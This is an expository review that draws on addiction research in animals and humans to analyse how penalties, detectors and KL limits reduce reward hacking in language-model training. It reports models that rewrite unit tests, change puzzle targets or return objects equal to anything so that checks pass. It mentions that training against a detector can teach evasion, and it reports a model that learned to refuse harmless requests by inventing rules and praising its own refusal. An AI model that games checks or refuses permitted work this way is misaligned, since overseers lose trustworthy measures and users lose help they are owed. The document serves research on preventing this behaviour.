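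Yang and colleagues give counts for three groups, in which 6 of 20, 6 of 20 and 12 of 24 mice persisted (24 of 64 in total). The others soon cut back. The exact share means little, because a clustering program sorted the mice into the two types, and such a program can split a group even when the differences are gradual. But the mice came from one inbred strain and had the same training, so differences in genes or opportunity cannot easily explain why only some persisted.

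The two types were equally willing to work when each stimulation required more pokes than the last, and they were equally sensitive to heat. The persistent mice had poked more often during training, which may reflect a stronger habit. Their superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals detect and avoid threats, also responded less to the shock. When the researchers suppressed this region in one group, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they activated it in another, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. So whether a mouse stopped seems to have depended more on how strongly its brain responded to the punishment than on how much it wanted the stimulation.

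Fewer mice persisted with cocaine than with laser stimulation. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reported that 8 of 35 mice kept taking cocaine when every third injection brought a similar shock. Differences between laboratories could explain the gap, but a 2021 experiment by Yue Li, Christian Lüscher and colleagues suggests another reason. Cocaine raises serotonin as well as dopamine. Mice with a mutation that prevents cocaine from raising serotonin were more likely to become compulsive, and drugs that raised serotonin made mice less likely to persist with laser stimulation. The rise in serotonin thus partly restrains cocaine use, and it is missing with the laser, which acts on dopamine neurons alone.

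Behaviour stays flexible even when the reward is direct stimulation. When Rossi and colleagues disconnected the laser, their mice immediately pressed the lever much less, whereas animals that work for food slow down gradually. The mice also learned not to press it when pressing delayed the stimulation.

### Rewards that displace a drug

A rival reward makes the alternative to a drug more attractive without changing the drug's value. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 94 percent preferred the saccharin, and many still did after long cocaine use. Saccharin also hijacks the reward system, because it tastes sweet but has no calories.

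*Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression of Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference* reports an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer the compartment where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different compartment reversed the preference and protected the mice when they later received cocaine again, but four further cocaine sessions overcame this protection.

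Redish's model predicts that a rival reward helps most before the drug's value has grown very large. This may explain why vouchers help many, but not all, people with cocaine addiction. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people counselling for cocaine dependence, and half of them also earned vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75 percent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 percent of the others. The voucher group's longest period without cocaine averaged about 12 weeks, compared with 6 for the others.

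The competing reward also has to be available when the animal chooses. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues let rats with long experience of methamphetamine choose between the drug and about a minute with another rat. The rats almost always chose the other rat, even if they had scored as addicted in earlier tests. When the researchers delayed the meeting or paired it with a shock, the rats went back to the drug.

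## Penalties that grow as a model exploits its reward

Developers can cut a model's reward whenever they catch it hacking, and some methods increase the penalty the more often it happens. These escalating penalties are the nearest machine counterpart of an opponent process, in which a strong pleasure triggers an unpleasant reaction, the b-process, that grows with repetition. They have reduced hacking in several experiments. Unlike the b-process, which responds to the pleasure itself, they need a separate detector to distinguish hacked rewards from legitimate ones.

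### A flat penalty for every detected hack

The simplest version applies the same penalty each time. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 6, 83, 96 and 10 make 57 as 83 − 96/6 − 10. The model receives one file with the numbers and a space for the answer, and another with the test that checks it. It returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. One trained model failed to find the solution above and rewrote the test so that any answer would pass. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

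The proxy reward is 1 whenever the test passes. Khalifa and colleagues also checked each answer against the original puzzle, so they knew which passes were hacks.

Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tried learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Most of the others learned to hack if they were first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2 percent happened to be hacks. After both stages of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked more than 96 percent of the puzzles, and the researchers used this model to test remedies. They reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A legitimate solution still earned 1, and a failure still earned 0.

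The penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, and larger ones worked better. Honest solving recovered and kept improving throughout training. Telling the model not to modify the test suppressed hacking faster but did more damage. Honest solutions fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40 percent with the milder one. Removing the hacked examples before the imitation stage worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

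The penalty also reduced hacking on programming problems that were not part of the training. The model hacked these problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests it could see. As the penalty increased, hacks fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard problem set, and from 14% to 3% on a harder set from LeetCode. The HumanEval rate was 3% before this training, so the penalty did not remove all the hacking the model had learned. These rates depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as a hack, which in some cases agreed only moderately well with human labels.

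Even the largest penalty left a hack with a reward of 0.25, which is more than an honest failure receives. This matters on puzzles that the model cannot solve, where a group may contain only hacks and failures. In such a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size, so one hack among seven failures still has an advantage of 2.65.

The penalty does make a difference when the group also contains honest solutions. Without it, four honest solutions and four hacks would all score 1, and training would favour neither. With p = 0.75, each honest solution has an advantage of 1 and each hack has an advantage of −1. A penalty of this size therefore works only if the model sometimes succeeds honestly.

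### When some hacks escape detection

In *Countdown-Code*, a hack requires changing a file, so a program can catch every hack by comparing the files before and after. Metoyer's penalty for resets was equally easy to apply. Most detectors miss some hacks, so the penalty for the hacks they catch has to make up for the ones they miss.

Suppose a hack gains one unit of reward over an honest attempt, the detector catches it with probability q, and each detection costs p. The average gain from hacking is

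1 − qp,

which is negative only if p is greater than 1/q.

| Share of hacks detected (q) | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

The calculation applies to each kind of hack separately. A detector that catches 90 percent of all hacks may catch only 1 percent of one rare kind, and that kind would then still increase the model's expected reward despite a penalty of 2.

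Detectors can be accurate when developers know what to look for. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built one for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before the model had learned to hack. The model's task was to write programs for a grader with known flaws. For example, a program could pass a test without computing the answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Another language model wrote examples of honest reasoning, of hacking, and of considering a hack but rejecting it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed these to GPT-OSS-20B and trained the detector to recognize hacking from the model's internal activity.

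They then froze the detector and used it during reinforcement learning to penalize each flagged token. An answer with many flagged tokens also lost its reward for passing the tests. Hacking became frequent in training without the detector but stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs that used it. The models trained with the detector also passed more new tests honestly than those trained without it. A linear probe, which is a simpler detector, produced similar results, so the success does not seem to depend on the more elaborate design.

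### A multiplier that rises and falls

A developer who doesn't know how large the penalty should be can let it adjust itself. The method multiplies each detected hack by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. After each update, λ changes according to how far the hack rate h is from a limit ε:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(h − ε)).

Here α is the step size. The multiplier rises while hacking exceeds the limit, falls when hacking is below it, and never becomes negative. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes this kind of update as standard for training under constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues used a similar one to hold reward scores at a target.

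Suppose the hack rate is 0.4, the limit is 0.05 and the step size is 0.5. The multiplier then rises by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.05), or 0.175, per update. If hacking stops, the multiplier falls by 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, per update. It rises seven times as fast as it falls because the limit is close to zero. With a limit of 0.2, it would rise and fall at the same speed, 0.1 per update.

If a hack gains one unit of reward and the detector catches every hack, λ has to exceed 1 to make hacking a net loss. Starting from zero, λ reaches 1.05 after six updates. If hacking then stops, λ would take 42 updates to return to zero, but after three it is down to 0.975 and hacking is a net gain again. If the model relapses to a hack rate of 0.4 for one update, λ rises by 0.175, and seven updates without hacking reverse the rise. One such relapse in every eight updates gives an average hack rate of 0.05, which is the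 limit. In this simple example, the method holds average hacking at the permitted level but doesn't eliminate it.

The same pattern appears in real training. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), a multiplier penalizing harmful answers rose while they exceeded the permitted level and fell once they were below it.

An adaptive multiplier λ can also reach the right penalty when the detector misses some hacks. If the detector catches half of them, λ keeps rising past 1 towards 2, as long as the detected rate remains above the limit. But if it catches only a tenth, a true hack rate of 0.4 gives a detected rate of 0.04. That is below the limit of 0.05, so λ falls.

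#### Repairing a model after training

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive multiplier to repair models that had already learned to hack their reward. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, an older open model. Their method first estimates what the original training rewarded. A new network sees five answers, one from the trained model and four from the model before training, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's score is used as the estimate of the reward.

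The second step breaks this score into many small features, such as restating the question or adding unnecessary warnings. Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's contribution on a small set of known hacks with its usual contribution. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the score on the hacks and does so by at least two standard deviations more than usual. This splits the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and the multiplier responds to the average size of the hacking part instead of a hack rate.

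They tested the repair on three problems: optimizing a proxy reward at the expense of a known true reward, learning to write long answers, and refusing too many harmless requests. Each column of the table covers one problem, and lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Proxy reward minus true reward | Rate of answers both longer and worse | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training with PPO | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% |
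| KL penalty | 1.42 | 0.35 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 0.32 | 16.8% |
| InfoRM reward model | 1.08 | – | 14.5% |
| Clean part of the reward only | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% |
| Clean part with a fixed penalty on the hacking part | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% |
| Clean part with an adaptive multiplier | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% |

The adaptive multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty, so its advantage is that nobody has to choose the size of the penalty by hand. Most of the improvement came from training on the clean part alone, which narrowed the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.62. The penalties narrowed it by only about 0.2 more. Finding the features that drive the hacking seems to matter more than how the penalty responds to them.

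The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so developers must already know roughly what the problem looks like. This limit applies to the hacking part of the reconstructed reward, so a hack that uses none of the flagged features could spread without changing the multiplier.

### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for new hacks while training continues. Dynalize starts with an ordinary reward model and no penalties. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers with a positive advantage, because training is about to reinforce them.

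When it finds such a habit, it writes a description that another model can check. One penalty, for instance, applies to any counselling reply that asks two or more separate questions at once. The penalty joins the list only if the habit appeared in answers to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

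r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply),

where r_RM is the reward model's score. If none of the answers in a step triggers a penalty, the program removes it from the list. Each penalty has a fixed size, but the total charge grows as the list gets longer. The training leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which therefore cannot cancel the size of a penalty.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps on two tasks. In one, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

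| Reward used in training | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the score kept rising while quality fell. Quality improved for longer and reached a higher peak with Dynalize, although it slipped a little by the end.

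By the end of training, about 60 percent of the unpenalized models' counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Almost every story they wrote contained "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit spread in the same way until the list included a penalty for it. The method cannot prevent a hack from starting, because it can add a penalty only after the behaviour has appeared in several answers.

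The list grew to cover 20 habits in counselling and 15 in story writing. The rarer habits disappeared within a few steps and their penalties were removed, while the most common ones persisted at low rates and continued to be penalized. A penalty for excessive length in stories was added at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45. At the end of training, the average counselling reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits, compared with more than four without penalties.

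#### Why not fix the reward model?

A developer could use the discovered hacks to train a better reward model, which would make the penalties unnecessary. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They added about 15,000 new pairs of replies to about 30,000 original pairs. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. They then retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy.

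Retraining did not prevent hacking. The benchmark score again rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model revealed mostly different habits from before. The retrained reward model was also no more accurate overall, at 78.6 percent on test pairs compared with 78.5 percent. Correcting known flaws in a reward model may therefore only replace one form of hacking with another, at least when the corrections come from a single round. Training on longer conversations, which gave the reward model access to the policy's earlier replies and their repetitions, did not prevent hacking either.

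This is the best evidence for updating penalties during training, but it is indirect because Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with the reward model alone, not with a fixed list of penalties. The main counselling comparison also used only one training run for each method. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have biased the results towards Dynalize, but two other judges preferred Dynalize by at least as wide a margin.

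### What sets off the penalty

A b-process responds to the strength of a pleasure, whether the cause is heroin or a harmless thrill. A direct copy in machine learning would penalize any unusually high score, so it would punish excellent answers as well as hacking. The penalties in these experiments instead depend on a file comparison, a pattern of internal activity or another model's judgement.

Penalties that depend on a detector are more selective than a b-process, but they do nothing about a hack that the detector does not recognize. The body can start to develop tolerance to a new drug without having a description of it. Dynalize is a partial exception because high scores guide its search, though a language model still has to decide which of the highly rewarded habits are bad. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions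 for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns.

One clear advantage of the machine version is that a high multiplier discourages the next hack. The model receives these penalties only when the detector flags its answer, and hacking again brings no relief. By contrast, a strong b-process can encourage the next dose, because another dose relieves withdrawal.

The penalties also apply only during training. A b-process returns whenever someone takes the drug, but a deployed model normally receives neither rewards nor penalties. Any protection after deployment has to come from what the model learned in training, so it matters that the flat penalty also reduced hacking on HumanEval.

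### The cost of false alarms

A detector that sometimes flags honest work makes that work less rewarding. Suppose it flags a share q of hacks and a smaller share f of honest attempts. A hack now earns 1 − qp on average and an honest failure earns −fp, so hacking stops paying only if

p > 1/(q − f).

If the detector catches half of hacks (q = 0.5) and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts (f = 0.05), the penalty must exceed about 2.2, and an honest attempt loses a tolerable 0.11 on average. If it catches only a tenth of hacks and f stays the same, the penalty must exceed 20 and an honest attempt loses 1 point on average. A correct solution worth 1 then earns no more than a blank answer that the detector never flags, so the model can learn to stop trying.

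The better detectors avoided this problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested theirs on 553 answers from a model that had learned to hack. The detector flagged every answer labelled as a hack and 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so some of the false alarms were reasonable. In one, the model decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code. Beigi and colleagues faced a similar risk when they penalized phrases typical of refusals, because a model should refuse some requests. With the adaptive multiplier, their model still refused 90.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 89.8 percent before the repair.

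False alarms are harder to define for Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. But the model that applies the penalties is given only one reply and its conversation at a time, so it cannot detect whether a habit is too common, and it penalises every instance. Some of the penalties discourage things a good counsellor might do, such as explaining at length why an exercise works or reassuring a patient that they needn't do it perfectly.

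Dynalize scored higher than the reward model alone on all five of the benchmark's measures, including clinical competence, so the benchmark showed no sign of harm. An average score could still miss harm to the occasional patient who needed the longer explanation.

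## KL penalties and other limits on how far a policy may move

A KL penalty lowers a model's reward for any behaviour that the model would seldom have produced before reinforcement learning. It needs no detector, so it can discourage hacks that nobody has thought of, whereas a penalty for detected hacks works only if a detector recognizes them. However, a KL penalty penalizes an equally unusual good answer just as much, and the model still gains from a hack whose reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

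### The objective and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum covers every possible answer y and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and the trained model writes them 90 and 10 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

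There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training estimates the KL divergence from the answers the model writes. In the PPO set-up that Fu and colleagues used, the program compares each token's probability under the trained model and the reference model, then subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.01, the program subtracts β × log 50, or about 3.9β.

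The full objective is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from answer y to answer y′. The objective changes in proportion to

[r(y′) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))] − [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

If the first bracket is larger, the move helps. If the second is larger, the opposite move helps. At the best policy no move can help, so the bracket must have the same value C for every answer:

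r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = C.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. A very large β keeps the model at the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward.

The formula also implies that answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Suppose a checker gives 1 to valid and fabricated proofs alike, and the reference model writes nine valid proofs for every fabricated one. The best policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter that lets through more of the accepted answers without changing their mix.

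### A one-in-a-million hack

Suppose ordinary answers score 0, and the reference model uses a hack in one answer in a million. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the hack by e^(10r), where r is the hack's reward. The table compares an unbounded reward with one capped at 1.

| Raw score of the hack | Hacked answers, unbounded reward | Hacked answers, reward capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
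| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| 3 | over 99.999% | 2.2% |

The penalty fails abruptly because it has a maximum. A model that hacks every time has a divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8, which gives the maximum penalty of 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38. A raw score can exceed that penalty, but capping the reward at 1 prevents this.

The cap would not work without the penalty, because the hack would still earn 1 where ordinary answers earn 0, and the best policy would always use it. The combination works even better if the model can also earn the full reward without hacking. If the reference policy writes an excellent answer that scores 1 in 10 percent of cases, the capped hack's share of the optimal policy's answers falls to about 0.001 percent. If the reward were instead unbounded and the hack scored 3, its share would be 99.98 percent.

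Even with the cap, the hack makes up most answers once β drops below 1/13.8 (about 0.072), and 99.8 percent of them at β = 0.05. A hack that the reference policy already uses in one answer per thousand reaches 96 percent at β = 0.1, with or without the cap. The cap and the KL penalty together therefore work against hacks that are rare under the reference policy, but much less well against hacks the model learned before reinforcement learning.

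Fu and colleagues' default KL coefficient for PAR, their saturating reward, was only 0.005. With that coefficient, switching entirely to a hack that the starting policy produces one time in a million adds a penalty of 0.07, while PAR gives a hacked answer up to 0.5 more reward than one that matches the reference answer. The penalty in those runs was too weak to deter such a hack at the optimum, so it probably does not explain PAR's success.

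Rare hacks are also hard to find in advance. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that writes bad answers with a small probability ε and a judge that overrates them. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the judge gives every bad answer 1 when it deserves −1. On samples from the untrained model, the judge's average error is two millionths of a point, so it looks almost perfect, yet the trained model gives mostly bad answers when β falls below the same 0.072.

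Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing answers for human labelling from a distribution that favours answers that training might make common. If this example has 100 different bad answers, labelling about 1,500 answers chosen this way is enough to find all of them with 95 percent probability, provided that training pressure is strong enough. Seventy million labels on ordinary samples would probably still miss several. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with labels on answers chosen by their method reduced hacking, but labels on ordinary samples did not.

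### Habit and instinct as anchors

Satiety and tolerance reduce what an animal gets from a reward, whereas a KL penalty does not change the reward model's scores. The penalty on a hack grows as the hack becomes more common, somewhat like tolerance. In the example above, it is zero when the hack appears once in a million answers, 0.46 at once in 10,000, 0.92 at once in 100 and 1.38 when every answer is a hack. But the penalty depends on distance from the reference policy and not on the reward, so an equally unusual answer that earns no reward receives the same penalty.

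Habit is a better candidate because it preserves behaviour even when the reward changes. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the food with illness. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing much as before. However, a habit forms around whatever has rewarded the animal, including a drug, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of addiction. The usual reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, so a hack cannot become part of it through repetition. If developers kept replacing the copy with the latest version of the model, the reference policy would behave more like a habit, and a hack that had become common would incur almost no KL penalty.

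Innate behaviour comes closer, since it exists before an animal learns from any reward. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box for food. When it had to handle two coins, it began rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, as raccoons do with food, even though this delayed its meal. It had returned to instinctive behaviour and away from what the trainers were rewarding. But the reward was real food, so the raccoon's instincts made it lose food rather than protecting it from a false reward.

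The comparisons with animal habits and instincts are both loose. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *Correlated Proxies* explain limits on how far a policy may move with a statistical argument that does not depend on biology. A proxy reward tends to be accurate for familiar behaviour and unreliable elsewhere, so it makes sense to keep the model close to familiar behaviour.

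### When a few errors are enormous

Early evidence suggested that the penalty had limits. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, first released in 2022, the gold-standard score rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point, which is a reason to keep the policy close to it (described in Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score at a given distance. In their set-up, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

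Kwa and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy is any good. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normally distributed error is.

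If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, yet give answers that are on average no better than the reference's. The proof constructs such policies by making extreme errors slightly more common. If the trained policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t, these errors add at least about t × 1/t = 1 to the average error. The table gives the divergence this requires for two kinds of error tail under the reference policy.

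| Error size t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence if the old probability was 1/t² | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, 1/t², the KL divergence needed for the same gain in proxy reward shrinks toward zero as t grows. Multiplying the new probabilities by 100 would raise the gain to about 100, and the KL divergence would still shrink toward zero. With the light tail, extreme errors are so rare under the reference that making them common enough for the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy changes almost none of its answers, so their average true value barely changes.

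If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues note that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes errors that depend on the kind of answer.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but found none that raised reward enough to justify the divergence. A policy that used the best one in 1 percent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of 13.35. The theorem therefore describes a possible failure that these models did not show. Both models are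 old, though, and a reward based on sales or clicks might have much heavier tails.

Even with heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training with a fixed coefficient to raise both the reward and the divergence, so it might not find the policies in the proof. They are more worried about training that adjusts the coefficient to hold the divergence at a target. A policy trained this way can still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it can free up some of the permitted divergence by lowering the quality of its other answers.

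A bounded reward rules out the failure if the bound applies to each answer, but bounding the average reward makes matters worse. Once a few extreme hacks have brought the average near its limit, better answers add almost nothing, so the policy does best by returning to the reference for everything else. PAR and simple ceilings avoid this problem because they bound each answer separately.

### Two tests in 2026

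A stronger KL penalty made little difference to reward hacking when the reward came from a language model acting as a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, which served as their gold standard. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against one of these judges, a version of Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first, using KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking when the gold standard scored them.

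The gold standard in this experiment, gpt-oss-120b, could be hacked. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama with a judge that reasoned before scoring and without a KL penalty, Llama learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. It refused even a request for an essay about good habits, and gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal a high score. High scores from gpt-oss-120b are therefore weaker evidence of quality. The KL comparison is less affected, because there gpt-oss-120b detected that the policies were getting worse.

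Li and colleagues found a case in which the penalty did harm. They trained a small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones.

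In the version where each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the hacked share to about 2 percent and raised accuracy to 0.978. A penalty coefficient of 0.3 kept the hacked share at its starting level and lowered accuracy to 0.821.

This happened because the same weights handle all 64 problems. Suppose the checker accepts "07" for only one problem. When the model writes "07" for any of the other 63, it fails, and the update makes "07" less likely on every problem. Ordinary training thus removed most of the hacks by accident. The KL penalty pulled the model back towards the mix of right and wrong answers it gave before training.

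The numbers fit the formula for the optimum. Because 13 percent of passing answers are wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 0.87 even if every answer passes. A KL coefficient of 0.3 also multiplies the odds of a passing answer by only e^(1/0.3), or about 28, so some answers still fail.

Li and colleagues also tested wrong answers that pass on every problem. In that case, no problem trains the model away from the hack, and GRPO without a KL penalty raised the hack's share of accepted answers by 66 percentage points. A penalty that kept the model close to its original mix of answers would be valuable there. The penalty therefore helps when the reference model hacks less than the trained model would without it.

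#### Why PAR's developers found a benefit

Fu and colleagues found the opposite of what both tests found. When they trained Gemma2-2B on the unshaped reward with PPO, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. With little restraint, their training turned a competent model into one that wrote nonsense, so keeping it near its starting point helped. Li and colleagues' unrestricted training made their model much better than the reference, and a KL penalty limited that improvement.

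This does not explain why Liu and colleagues' policies kept hacking, since those also got worse without a penalty. One possible reason is that GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which changes the weight of a fixed penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 after the division is equivalent to 0.02 before it.

A penalty that keeps the score down may also stabilize PPO's value network, much as PAR does, but GRPO has no value network. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to 1,200 steps, and a penalty that only slows hacking may look useless after a long run even if it would have looked successful after a short one. Nobody has tested these explanations side by side.

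Developers have moved away from the KL penalty when training reasoning models. Li and colleagues remark that training with automatic checkers often uses little or no KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it did not improve their results. A model must move far from where it started to learn long chains of reasoning, and the penalty grows with that distance. But dropping the penalty also removes a limit on unusual behaviour that works without anyone having to recognize a hack.

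### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

A KL penalty on actions can miss a policy whose small deviations add up over time. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a program that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions at each step, but the patient's blood glucose eventually ends up far outside the healthy range.

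The proposed remedy compares how much time the two policies spend in each situation. Let μ be the share of time, discounted for the future, that a policy spends in a given state taking a given action. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = the average of (μ/μ_ref − 1) over what the trained policy does.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes behavior that is very rare under the reference policy far more than KL divergence does, because it uses the ratio μ/μ_ref itself, while KL uses the ratio's logarithm. If a policy raises the frequency of a hack from one in a million to 2 percent and otherwise stays the same, the KL divergence is only 0.18, but the chi-squared divergence is about 400.

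This divergence appears in a guarantee about the true reward. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations of the relevant reward. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c.

If c is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The one-in-a-million hack at 2 percent would need a proxy gain of about 12 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The paper proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can give this kind of guarantee.

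The experiments compared penalties in five settings, with five training runs for each. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient, and higher numbers are better. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
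| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. A KL penalty on actions roughly matched the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose settings, while the chi-squared penalty improved on it. For a chatbot that writes one answer, penalties on states and on actions are equivalent, and the two results there differ by less than the spread between KL runs. Whether the penalty applied to states or actions sometimes mattered more than which divergence it used. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on visited states gave the best result (−10.24).

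A penalty on states would suit the boat race. A reference policy that finishes the course spends little time in the lagoon, so the penalty would grow as the boat spent more time there. But developers cannot calculate the divergence directly and have to train another network to estimate it. The correlation c and the choice of the best coefficient for the table's results also depend on the true reward, which developers usually cannot measure in full.

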